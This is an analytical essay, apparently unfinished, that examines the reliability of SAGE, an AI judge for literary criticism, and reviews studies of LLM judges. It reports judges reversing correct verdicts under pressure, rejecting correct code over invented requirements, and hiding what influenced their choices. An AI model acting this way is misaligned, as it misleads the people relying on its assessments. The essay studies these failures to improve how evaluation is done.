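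The judge returned its scores in a structured file after every round, and Wang and Zhou say they have published the scores from all 600 evaluations. If the published files include the intermediate rounds, someone else could count the Round 2 revisions.

In the September paper, Wang and Zhou nevertheless claim that self-reflection, bias mitigation and cross-validation make evaluation more reliable on such tasks than a single pass can. They report no single-pass scores, so their data don't support this claim.

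Convergence also differs from repeatability, which is tested by scoring the same story again from the start. Even good repeatability wouldn't show that a judge is unbiased. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models scored each answer three times. Llama 3 8B was consistent in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 92.3%, but on writing tasks their scores had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.13 with human ratings. Larger models may do better, but they could still make the same mistake consistently, such as always judging quiet grief to be shallow.

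Research on AI judges in general has the same gap. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) finds that researchers have extensively tested whether judges repeat their scores, but have paid little attention to whether the scores measure the intended quality.

### Agreement between the judge and the validator

The validator's scores differed from the judge's by less than 0.3 on average. However, the validator had probably read the judge's arguments before scoring, and both sets of scores came from GPT-5-mini.

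*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when one model marks another's answers, it accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider. SAGE's validator is an extreme case because the same model produces the work and marks it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information is lost when judges share errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, was contradicted by it, or neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and calculated the number of effective votes:

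effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are independent (φ = 0) and as one vote if they all make the same errors (φ = 1). Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

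With the same φ, two judges would be worth 1.44 votes. Two calls to one model probably share more errors than calls to models from different companies. If φ were 0.9, for example, the second call would add only 0.05 of a vote. Kohli's task has more clear-cut answers than literary criticism, so the exact figures don't apply to SAGE.

AI judges can also agree with each other while disagreeing with experts. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared two models' judgments of research reviews with those of specialists. The models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they matched the specialists poorly. The specialists agreed with one another 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so differences in taste alone don't explain the mismatch. The paper's explanation is that the models share a preference for fluent, well-formatted text.

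Newer judges follow the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three recent fast models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a model that returns probabilities and no text, on seven collections of essays, dialogues and other texts that people had graded on ordered scales. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human grades. For essays by language learners, average agreement was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 with the human grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy human grades or a common tendency to grade strictly could produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the people were right.

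SAGE's agreement above 94% could mean that Round 2 removed the judge's bias and the validator confirmed the result, or equally that the bias survived and the validator shared it. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the figure reflects consistency between two AI evaluators, not agreement with professional critics.

### Canonical, pulp and model-written stories

SAGE separates stories by people from stories by language models on every layer:

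| Group | Cultural (L4) | Emotional (L5) | Existential (L6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 3.96 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 4.02 |
| Pulp | 3.83 | 4.04 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
| Language models | 2.55 | 3.36 | 2.59 | 2.83 |

The gap between canonical and model-written stories is 1.41 points on L4 and 1.36 on L6, but only 0.79 on L5. Wang and Zhou argue that models can learn emotional patterns from the fiction in their training data, whereas cultural criticism and philosophy require an author to take a stance. Their best evidence is the pulp stories, whose writers also relied on formulas but which still scored well above the models' stories on culture and philosophy.

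Other explanations are possible, since the models were small and most of their stories were probably shorter than the human ones. Neither these explanations nor Wang and Zhou's depends on the bias check.

A judge with strong Western norms could produce the same ranking. The pulp stories come from American magazines, and many of the canonical authors are European or American. A penalty on the few canonical stories from elsewhere would barely change the average over all 50. If the judge marked down five of the 50 by a full point each, the average would fall by only 0.1. To detect such a penalty, Wang and Zhou would have to report averages by the stories' culture of origin.

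The two papers also conflict on whether the small difference between canonical and pulp fiction is significant. In May, Wang and Zhou reported that it was significant on all three layers, with p-values below 0.001, though they also gave a weaker value for L4, below 0.01. In September, they reported that it was not significant on any layer.

The published averages and standard deviations fit the September account better. Treating each story as one observation gives t-values of about 1.5 on L4, 1.8 on L5 and 2.1 on L6. A t-value measures a difference relative to its expected random variation. Significance usually requires a t-value of about 2, or more after correcting for several comparisons, and a p-value below 0.001 would require about 3.4. Even if the two modes count as separate observations, the highest t-value is only 2.9. In September, Wang and Zhou conclude that SAGE distinguishes people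 from models better than it distinguishes among human authors. Cultural bias, however, would mostly show up as differences among human authors.

### The repeat with Claude Sonnet

For the September paper, Claude Sonnet scored 30 of the stories in both modes. One of the 60 combinations failed, which left 59 pairs of scores per layer:

| Layer | GPT-5-mini average | Claude average | Average difference per pair | Correlation |
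|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural (L4) | 3.46 | 2.87 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Emotional (L5) | 3.83 | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Existential (L6) | 3.44 | 2.97 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Claude's scores were about half a point lower on average. Wang and Zhou attribute this to different calibration and argue that the ranking matters more than the level. That is reasonable for comparing stories, but half a point can move a story from moderate to weak on SAGE's scale. The average difference also exceeds SAGE's threshold of 0.5 for flagging a disagreement on every layer. The two calls to GPT-5-mini differed by less than half as much, probably in part because they came from the same model.

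The correlations are high partly because the stories differ so much in quality. GPT-5-mini's average scores for the subset are about what one would expect from ten canonical, ten pulp and ten model-written stories. If that was the mix, and Claude's scores separated the three groups as clearly as GPT-5-mini's did, the correlations would be about 0.6 on L4, 0.4 on L5 and 0.5 on L6 even with the two models' scores uncorrelated within each group. The actual correlations are higher, so the scores probably also correlate somewhat within the groups.

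SAGE's result for emotion is the weakest. Across all 100 stories, GPT-5-mini's emotional scores correlated slightly more with its own existential scores (0.68) than with Claude's emotional scores (0.64). A general impression of quality may be driving part of the emotional score, and a check on emotional norms might not affect that part. However, rank correlations are more favorable to SAGE, at 0.75 between the two models' emotional scores and 0.62 between GPT-5-mini's emotional and existential scores.

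The repeat with Claude doesn't establish Wang and Zhou's conclusion that reliability is "a property of the architecture, not the specific model", because Claude went through the same five rounds. Two capable models might agree just as well after a single round, and only a run without the other rounds could show whether the architecture contributed anything. The repeat also can't reveal a norm that both models share. If both mark down restrained stories, that bias makes their scores agree more.

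### Scores for stories the judge had not read

In half of the 600 evaluations, the judge had the title and author but no text. Its averages were almost the same as in text-only mode: 3.65 versus 3.63 on L4, 3.93 versus 3.98 on L5, and 3.59 versus 3.60 on L6.

Wang and Zhou offer two interpretations and think both are partly true. The optimistic one is that a story's qualities can be found both in the text and in what critics have written about it, so judging from either gives the same score. The cautious one is that text-only mode can't exclude the judge's memory, because a famous story's style may trigger what the judge has learned about it.

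*What is Good?* (2026) provides good evidence for the cautious reading. It examined a model's reasoning as it rated 30 passages and found that the model frequently identified the author and title before giving a rating. For George Orwell's "Shooting an Elephant", the model's reasoning included the line "Nobel-level might be excessive for this excerpt alone". SAGE's judge may likewise rely on reputation in both modes when it rates a story by Kafka or Hemingway, in which case the averages would be expected to match.

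Neither reading explains why the averages also barely changed for the language models' stories, which have no critics or reputation. The simplest explanation for these stories is that the judge knew nothing about them in title-only mode but still produced plausible scores.

It may have had some clues. The dataset by lars76 records each story's prompt, theme, period and the model that wrote it. If Wang and Zhou made up the missing title or author's name from these, the judge could have learned that a model wrote the story. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, show how much this can matter. Thirteen models chose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and imitations by GPT-4:

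| Labels on the passages | Models chose the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|
| None | 49.4% |
| Correct | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% |

The labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for human readers. The models had to choose the passage that better matched a given style, which differs from scoring a story. Still, a judge with the same bias could give a low score to any story labeled with a model's name.

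Knowing only an answer's source can also be enough to match human grades reasonably well. One collection that Rao and Callison-Burch used contains answers to questions from Reddit. A simple rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer matched the human grade 68.1% of the time. None of the judges that read the answers did significantly better or worse.

Equal averages also don't show that the two modes agree on individual stories. Suppose that a judge knows only that three stories are by language models and gives each one the score it expects from such stories:

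| Story | Text-only | Title-only |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| C | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.8 |

*Illustrative scores.*

The averages are identical, but the title-only scores contain no information about which story is best. Wang and Zhou compared the modes with paired t-tests, which detect only a difference in averages, so they would find no difference for these three stories. The correlation between a story's two scores, or the average absolute gap between them, would show whether the modes agree.

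The result also raises doubts about Round 2, because the judge can reread a scene only in text-only mode. If rereading had corrected many scores in one direction, the averages in the two modes would probably have moved apart. They did not, so the corrections were few, cancelled out, or happened to match what the judge did without the text.

Wang and Zhou instead regard the similar averages as an advantage, because SAGE can then evaluate new works with as much confidence as famous ones. That confidence would be misplaced for a new story from a little-studied tradition in title-only mode, since the judge can return an ordinary-looking score with no information about the work beyond its title.

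### The critics' rankings and Lu Xun

Wang and Zhou come closest to using an outside standard when they compare SAGE's rankings with critics' opinions. They took 15 pairs of stories with established reputations, five for each layer, and checked whether SAGE ranked each pair in the same order as the critics. It did for 13 pairs (87%), including all five on L5 and all five on L6, which leaves three of five on L4.

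Tossing a coin for each pair would give at least 13 matches out of 15 about 0.4% of the time. The September paper gives this probability as 3.1% in one place, but that is the probability of getting five out of five, so the paper understates the evidence for SAGE. The L4 result, three out of five, is at chance level, because a coin would do at least that well half the time. But five pairs are too few to show that the judge was guessing, because a judge that got 80% of all pairs right would still get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time.

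Even the good results may partly reflect what the judge has memorised about the stories. In title-only mode, Wang and Zhou ask it for the critics' consensus, and in text-only mode it may recognise a famous story. It can then rank the story correctly from its reputation, without assessing its emotional or philosophical qualities.

Both misses on L4 placed Lu Xun below a Western author. One was Raymond Carver, who wrote about working-class Americans, and the other was Robert W. Chambers, an American who wrote Gothic tales in the 1890s. These are the most suggestive results in either paper, because L4 is the only layer where Round 2 has no question about projection. In their general description of Round 2, Wang and Zhou say the judge looks for inappropriate assumptions about cultural contexts, but the published L4 prompt contains no question about them. The standing rule against imposing norms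 still applied, as did the validator's review.

Wang and Zhou call the two cases "interpretively interesting rather than merely anomalous". In their view, Carver's precise social observation and Chambers's cultural anxiety count as cultural density by SAGE's criteria, and critics have paid too little attention to these qualities. This may be true of Carver, since a story can be full of precise social detail without having the historical importance of Lu Xun's work. But no result could count against SAGE if the 13 matches are treated as evidence for it and the two misses as discoveries about the critics.

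The judge may have missed much of the Chinese detail. In Lu Xun's "Medicine" (1919), for example, two families have the surnames Hua and Xia, which together form an old name for China, but an English reader sees only two surnames. Text-only mode bars the judge from using outside knowledge of Chinese culture, so it would have to ignore the connection even if it noticed it. A projection question in Round 2 would not solve this unless Wang and Zhou also relaxed that rule. American details need less explanation for a judge trained mostly on English text.

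Two pairs are too few to decide between these explanations. They also aren't independent, because both involve Lu Xun and possibly the same story, so one low score for him could have caused both misses. If the two misses had fallen at random among the 15 pairs, both would have landed on L4 about one time in ten. The perfect results on L5 and L6 are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of those pairs included a non-Western story. If none did, the results provide no evidence that the projection checks work.

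In the May paper, Wang and Zhou claim "reliability comparable to expert literary criticism", although no expert scored the stories. But they also say that validation against professional critics is still essential, that the results may not apply to other languages and cultural traditions, and that readers should not treat SAGE's scores as ground truth.

This caution is justified. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 subjective qualities. The rank correlation between the two, which can run from −1 to 1, was above 0.3 only for elaboration and was 0.01 for surprise. The model did not go through SAGE's five rounds, which might have improved its ratings. Wang and Zhou's results can't show whether the rounds would have helped, because they include no human ratings of the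 stories.

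## Whether a judge can correct itself, and how to test it

A bias-check round relies on a judge to find its own errors. Suppose the judge has written that the villagers in a story burn a drowned man's nets, a detail it invented, and that the widow washes her husband's rice bowl, which is in the story. On review, it might correctly remove the burning nets. It might keep them because it decides the custom suits a fishing village. Or it might withdraw the rice bowl because a question about fabricated details led it to expect a fabrication.

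Either the first or the third outcome could change a score. Wang and Zhou report no test that would distinguish these outcomes, but other researchers have studied self-review in mathematics, factual questions and comparisons of chatbot answers.

### Early findings

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), one of the first studies, concluded that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. It also recommended comparing self-correction with methods that combine several separate answers, since both use extra computing. By that standard, SAGE's five rounds would need to do better than the average of five separate first assessments.

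*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models could fix a mistake once they knew where it was. The main difficulty seemed to be finding it. A program that matches quotations against the story can show a judge which ones are wrong, whereas a general question about fabricated details leaves the judge to find the errors itself.

Models also gave in too easily. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that their performance dropped when a user challenged their answers. The models in these studies are long out of date, but researchers still find both problems in newer ones.

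### Errors in a model's own answer

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and compared how often the model still reached the right result:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

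If a model corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct their errors but didn't use it.

A bias-check round may work partly like that "Wait", because it interrupts the judge and makes it look back. Tsui's 64.5% therefore probably overstates the problem for SAGE, whose judge gets a new instruction before it reviews anything.

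His results for naturally occurring errors are more worrying. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own mistakes when he presented those mistakes as someone else's. An invented funeral custom is a mistake of this kind.

The surrounding task can also keep a judge from correcting itself. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) uses 300 false claims to show that models may correct a claim presented alone but accept it within a routine task. SAGE's judge reviews its claims during a scoring task with a fixed output format. It might correct itself better if asked about each custom in a separate question.

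### A judge that reviews its own verdict

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a bias-check round. Three models judged answers under seven kinds of bias, with 500 items for each. In one condition, the prompt warned the judge about the bias. In another, the judge gave a verdict, analysed it for that bias and decided again. This review improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias.

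| Judge and source of bias | No check | Warning first | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, longer answers | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B, longer answers | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fake citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, fake citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, fake citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

*Share of correct verdicts, from Yin and colleagues.*

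With fake citations, the warning worked better than the review. The review corrected only 28 of the 106 wrong choices Claude had made without a check. Claude often recognised that the citation was fake but still defended its verdict. In one case, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but saw no bias in choosing the answer that cited it, because that answer addressed the question more directly.

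A literary judge could defend a projection in the same way. It might acknowledge that people in the village hide their grief, but say it gave the scene a 2 because the writing was thin. That may be true, but we can't tell from the judge's own explanation.

Yin and colleagues also told Claude that the verdict under review came from a different model, which changed the results by at most 0.8 percentage points. This doesn't contradict Tsui's finding, because Claude reviewed the verdict in a fresh prompt in both cases. Merely attributing a rationale to someone else is therefore unlikely to help much.

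Naming the bias in the prompt mattered somewhat more. When the prompt told Claude to look for "any systematic bias", its accuracy with longer answers rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%. But the general prompt worked about as well as the specific one for answer order and emotional tone. As *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) points out, a general prompt is useful when nobody knows in advance which biases will occur.

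These results support self-review, but they provide little evidence about over-correction. In Yin and colleagues' three new question sets, the wrong answer always had the feature that might mislead the judge. In the set with fake citations, for example, a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The judges also gave no reasons for their first verdicts, so they had no rationale to review. Yin and colleagues say that creative writing remains untested.

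### Errors that the question suggests

A judge can also change a correct verdict because a follow-up question implies that it was wrong. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each choose between 100 pairs of chatbot answers. A neutral request to reconsider changed none of the 200 verdicts. Challenges that favoured the other answer changed 49%, and those that claimed experts disagreed changed 74%.

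Most of these changes made the verdicts worse. Where Dutta and Moharir had human preferences to compare with, about 68 in 100 first verdicts were right. The challenges reversed 45% of the right verdicts and 54% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 verdicts, about 31 changed from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right, so 64% of the changes were for the worse. If most scores are right to begin with, a check can spoil more scores than it corrects, even when it is somewhat more likely to change a wrong score than a right one.

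In a second experiment, Dutta and Moharir chose the favoured answer independently of the judge's first verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, with no overall shift towards the favoured answer. SAGE's questions also put less pressure on the judge than a claim that experts disagree, though the question about restraint still favours a higher score.

The judges' new reasons had little in common with their original ones, which suggests that they often justified the change after making it. Dutta and Moharir propose requiring a judge to identify a substantive error before changing its verdict. A literary judge could meet this requirement by quoting the sentence it had misread, but not by saying only "I undervalued her restraint."

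Models that review code have the same problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs because they invented requirements or predicted failures without evidence. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models looked for faults in 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B reported a fault in seven and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in five, but o3-mini reported none. The differences are uncertain with so few queries, but the o3-mini result shows that false alarms aren't inevitable.

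### Influences that the rationale leaves out

Self-review is also limited by what the judge wrote down. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of factual answers and pairs of short creative texts. They added invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025 or a description of the author as educated or uneducated, then swapped the labels within each pair. The swap changed the rate at which judges chose the first text by an average of 23 percentage points for creative writing and 18 for factual answers. The judges mentioned the label in about 2% of their reasons for creative writing, compared with 10% for factual answers.

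The most extreme result for dates came from Claude 3 Haiku. Swapping the dates on creative texts changed its choices by 71 percentage points, although it never mentioned a date. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect on any of the models. All six models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges.

A bias-check round can easily find "she does not weep" in a judge's rationale and question the assumption behind it. But it has much less evidence to examine if the same assumption leads the judge to write only that the scene is "underdeveloped". The projection may then show only in the scores, when the judge repeatedly rates restrained scenes lower than equally good explicit ones.

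### Review by a different model

A second model may catch errors that the first one misses, but the advantage can be small. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared how often models flagged correct image labels as errors. On one dataset, the best reviewer from another model made 2,692 of these false alarms, compared with 2,805 when GPT-4o reviewed its own labels. On two other datasets, the counts were 6,087 against 6,395 and 514 against 594. The outside reviewer therefore made 4% to 13% fewer false alarms, but the comparison somewhat favours it by using the best one for each task.

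Yin and colleagues also tested a small model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases in judges. On the three biases it had not been trained to detect, its advice reduced accuracy in five of nine cases, whereas self-review improved accuracy in all nine. The small model might have done better with suitable training, but using a different model as the reviewer does not guarantee improvement, particularly if both models lack information about the story's culture.

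How a disagreement is presented may matter as much as the choice of reviewer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compares presenting it as a user's objection in a conversation with presenting it as two answers side by side, and hypothesizes that a model gives in more readily to the objection. A reviewer of literary assessments could see the first and revised versions side by side.

The reviewer should not know which version is the revision. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines twelve biases, including the tendency to score an answer differently after learning that someone has refined it. A reviewer with this bias might approve the second version simply because it was revised.

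### The Curse of Knowledge study

Another way to improve a judge is to give it more information, such as a reference answer, detailed criteria or background on a culture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested when this helps. On ordinary pairs of answers, a reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. The researchers then had another model rewrite the weaker answers to exploit the reference. On these pairs, the reference lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 4.5 points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length.

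In a creative writing test, the judges had a good story as a reference, and Li and colleagues rewrote other texts to follow its approach. For four of the five judges, the score rose by at least half a point in 44% to 53% of cases, compared with 7% to 19% for texts they had not rewritten. A judge that uses Hemingway's station story as its example of restraint might similarly reward an imitation of Hemingway over a different kind of quiet story.

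Li and colleagues also tested stereotypes in role-playing dialogues by giving characters behaviour that fitted a stereotype but contradicted the scene. Scores rose enough to count as a success in 7% to 20% of cases, compared with 4% to 15% without the change. The effect is small, but background notes on a culture could similarly help the judge with a typical story and mislead it when an author adds a tea ceremony only for atmosphere.

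When judges checked many detailed criteria at once, they listed no more than about 15 problems, even when a dialogue had 20. When they checked one criterion at a time, they missed fewer problems but still reported one or two in dialogues that had none. SAGE's bias check has the judge look for specific errors on one layer, so it could produce similar false alarms.

### BiasScope and unknown biases

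SAGE can look only for errors that Wang and Zhou thought to list. Ye and colleagues' earlier study also used a fixed list. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for new biases automatically.

BiasScope starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers, one better than the other. A second model, called the teacher, rewrites the worse answers to appeal to one of these biases. The judge then compares the answers in each pair and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, BiasScope has it explain its reasoning further, and the teacher looks for new biases in these explanations. BiasScope found, for example, a preference for novelty and a preference for answers that exactly match the source text.

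To test each suspected bias, the teacher then rewrites the worse answers in a separate dataset to appeal to that bias. BiasScope keeps the bias on its list if the judge makes more errors than before. The process repeats up to four times. Lai and colleagues found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small open models. Appealing to these biases raised the models' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

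The second step is important because the judge's explanations may leave out what influenced it. BiasScope uses the explanations only to identify possible biases, which it then tests by experiment. It counts a bias as confirmed if the error rate rises at all, so some of the biases on its list could be due to chance.

Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of its 1,178 items, while the best of the five models tested was wrong on 20.4%. The test is hard partly because they kept only items that another model had twice judged wrongly. But the results show that biases found in a small model can also affect larger ones.

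BiasScope has not been used to find cultural biases in literary judgement. To adapt it, researchers would need pairs of stories that native readers had ranked. They might find, for instance, that a judge favours stories that explain local customs to outsiders, an error that SAGE's questions don't cover. Native readers would also have to confirm that each rewritten story was still the worse one, because adding an explanation can improve a story.

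### Testing the fabrication check with planted errors

To test whether a judge can find invented details, researchers can plant some and count how many it catches. They would first have people check a set of rationales against the stories and remove any errors. Then they would give some of the rationales a false quotation, an invented custom or a real custom that the story doesn't mention. Over-readings are less suitable because readers may disagree about whether they are errors.

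Suppose that the test has 200 rationales, 40 of them with one planted error each. The judge flags 30 rationales, 24 of them correctly:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| No planted error | 6 | 154 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

*Illustrative numbers.*

Two figures summarise the result:

precision = correct flags / all flags = 24 / 30 = 0.80

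recall = correct flags / all planted errors = 24 / 40 = 0.60

The judge is usually right when it flags an error, but it misses 16 of the 40. A flag should count as correct only if it identifies the planted detail, since a judge could flag the right rationale for the wrong reason.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. The judge raised false alarms on 6 of 160 clean rationales, or 3.75%. If only 10 of the 200 rationales contained an error, the same judge would catch about six and raise about seven false alarms. Its precision would fall to roughly 0.46, even though it was no worse at the task. Researchers should therefore plant errors at about the rate found in real rationales, or adjust for the difference.

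Forty errors give only a rough estimate of recall. With 24 caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.74. The estimate may also be too high, because planted errors don't come from the judge's own false beliefs. Tsui's low figures for natural errors are a reason to add a second set of inventions people have found in the judge's real rationales.

For some of the rationales, researchers should replace the fabrication check with a neutral request to reread. If the neutral request catches 15 of the 40 errors, the specific questions add only nine. Researchers should also test whether catching an error corrects the score. They could plant a false detail in the judge's notes before it scores the story, then see whether the check brings the score back to what the judge gives with clean notes.

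### Testing the projection check with matched passages

Projection has no false sentence to plant, so the test has to use scores. Researchers could write pairs of passages about the same event, one restrained and one explicit, and keep the pairs that native readers rate as equally good. In the restrained version of the widow's scene, she asks about the nets and washes the clean bowl again. The explicit version might read:

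> She washed his rice bowl and began to cry. "I keep thinking he'll want it tonight," she said. Her son told her that the nets were dry.

The judge scores each passage in a separate conversation. Researchers then make two copies of each conversation and continue one with the bias check and the other with a neutral request to reread the passage. Both copies start from the same first assessment, so later differences can't be due to different first scores. The average results over many pairs might look like this:

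| | Restrained | Explicit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native readers | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Judge, first score | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| After the neutral request | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| After the bias check | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

*Illustrative scores.*

The gap falls by 0.5 with the check and by 0.1 with the neutral request, so the check itself accounts for 0.4 of the fall. A gap of 0.3 remains, so the judge still favours explicit emotion.

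The neutral request is necessary because some judges change their verdicts even when nobody asks them to reconsider. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same 500 pairs of answers twice with identical instructions. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result changed for 21.2% of the pairs. Dutta and Moharir's judges changed only 1% of their verdicts on a repeat, so researchers have to measure this rate for each judge.

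They should also report both scores, not just the gap. If the check had lowered the explicit passages' score to 3.1 and left the restrained ones' at 2.8, the gap would also be 0.3, but the judge's scores would be further from the native readers' on the explicit passages and no closer on the restrained ones.

A placebo question, such as whether the judge had penalised the passage for being set near the sea, would show how much the judge changes its scores only because a question suggests bias. Tapwal and colleagues used a similar control when they gave summaries credible but uninformative labels. If the placebo question also raises the restrained passages' scores by half a point, the judge is probably responding to the suggestion of bias rather than to the widow's behaviour.

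### A control for over-correction

A check that passes all these tests might still just reward quiet writing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change when a small edit alters that quality. The matched passages test the first condition, but testing the second requires quiet passages that actually convey less.

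The earlier scene in which the widow washes the dishes, eats dinner and goes to bed would be suitable. Suppose that native readers give such thin passages an average of 2.0, and so does the judge at first. The bias check could then have either of these effects:

| Passages | First score | Neutral request | Check that distinguishes them | Check that rewards quietness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
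| Thin | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

*Illustrative scores.*

Both checks raise the scores of restrained passages by 0.4 more than the neutral request does, so they do equally well on the matched-passage test. But the second check also raises the scores of thin passages by 0.4, so it favours all quiet passages equally and makes the judge no better at recognising which ones convey grief.

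## How judges compare with native readers on cultural errors

In a bias-check round, a judge can correct only the cultural errors it recognises on rereading. *JuICE* (May 2026), a benchmark, tests this ability by comparing the errors judges find in a text with those native speakers find. The texts are stories, creative ideas and practical advice written by language models, not judges' rationales. But a judge that misses a false custom in a story would probably also miss it in its own assessment.

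### How native speakers marked the errors

The benchmark has 1,050 responses to everyday requests set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5-mini (SAGE's judge) wrote the responses in English and, for the three Asian countries, also in the main local language. Another model then removed grammatical mistakes so that they would not dominate the results.

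The 44 annotators had each spent at least half their life in the country they were judging. For each response, two annotators and two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, independently marked the passages that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Each annotator then reviewed the other's marks, and both reviewed the models' marks. An error stayed in the data only if every reviewer accepted it. The final set has 7,470 errors, about seven per response.

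Gemini and GPT models helped write the answer key. On average, Gemini 3 Pro marked 4.9 errors per response and GPT-5.1 marked 3.3, compared with 2.3 for the human annotators. Most of the 7,470 errors therefore probably come from models, although people approved each one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also one of the judges being tested, later merged duplicates and rewrote the explanations.

The annotators were a narrow sample of readers. Most came from university communities, and all those outside the United States were under 45. Thirteen of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older readers might have noticed other errors, for instance in scenes about funerals.

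### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE* separates thin cultural errors from thick ones. A thin error is a false statement that someone can look up. A thick error is a wrong connotation, a poor fit or missing context that local readers notice even though no fact is wrong. The terms come from Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description", which also influenced SAGE's cultural criteria.

One story set in Bangladesh, for example, places a character in a coffee shop. A fact-checker would accept this because Bangladesh has coffee shops, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another text calls the scent of jasmine a harbinger of peace, but in Indonesia, especially Java, people associate a sudden strong scent of jasmine with death and the presence of spirits.

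| Type | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | Inaccuracy | A text mentions a bachelor's degree that the university doesn't offer |
| Thick | Incoherence: real things in an unnatural combination | Korean bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles |
| Thick | Specificity: a concept that is too broad or too narrow | An Indonesian text equates religious activities with Islamic study |
| Thick | Connotation: the wrong symbolic or emotional meaning | Jasmine stands for peace |
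| Thick | Missingness: the absence of essential context | A football fan in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda, where beer with fried chicken is the custom |

The same division applies to language. A misspelling is thin, but a slogan such as "Nailed It!" in a product for Korean students is thick, because the idiom may not sound encouraging to them.

A judge often needs the same knowledge to catch a thick error, which is a fault in the text, and to avoid projection, which is a fault in its own standard. If it wrongly treats jasmine as a symbol of peace, it may read a frightening scene as calm and mark it down for lacking tension.

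Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of those that Gemini 3 Pro found and 24.0% of those that GPT-5.1 found. Gemini 3 Pro may still have found as many thick errors as people did, because it marked about twice as many errors overall as the average annotator. The distinction between thick errors and other types is also unclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted most of the errors into types, and in a sample it agreed with people (kappa of 0.56) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.59).

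### How many errors the judges found

The researchers then had ten models look for errors in the same responses. They measured recall (the share of errors found) and precision (the share of correct flags), counting a flag as correct if it matched an error in the answer key. The F1 score combines the two measures:

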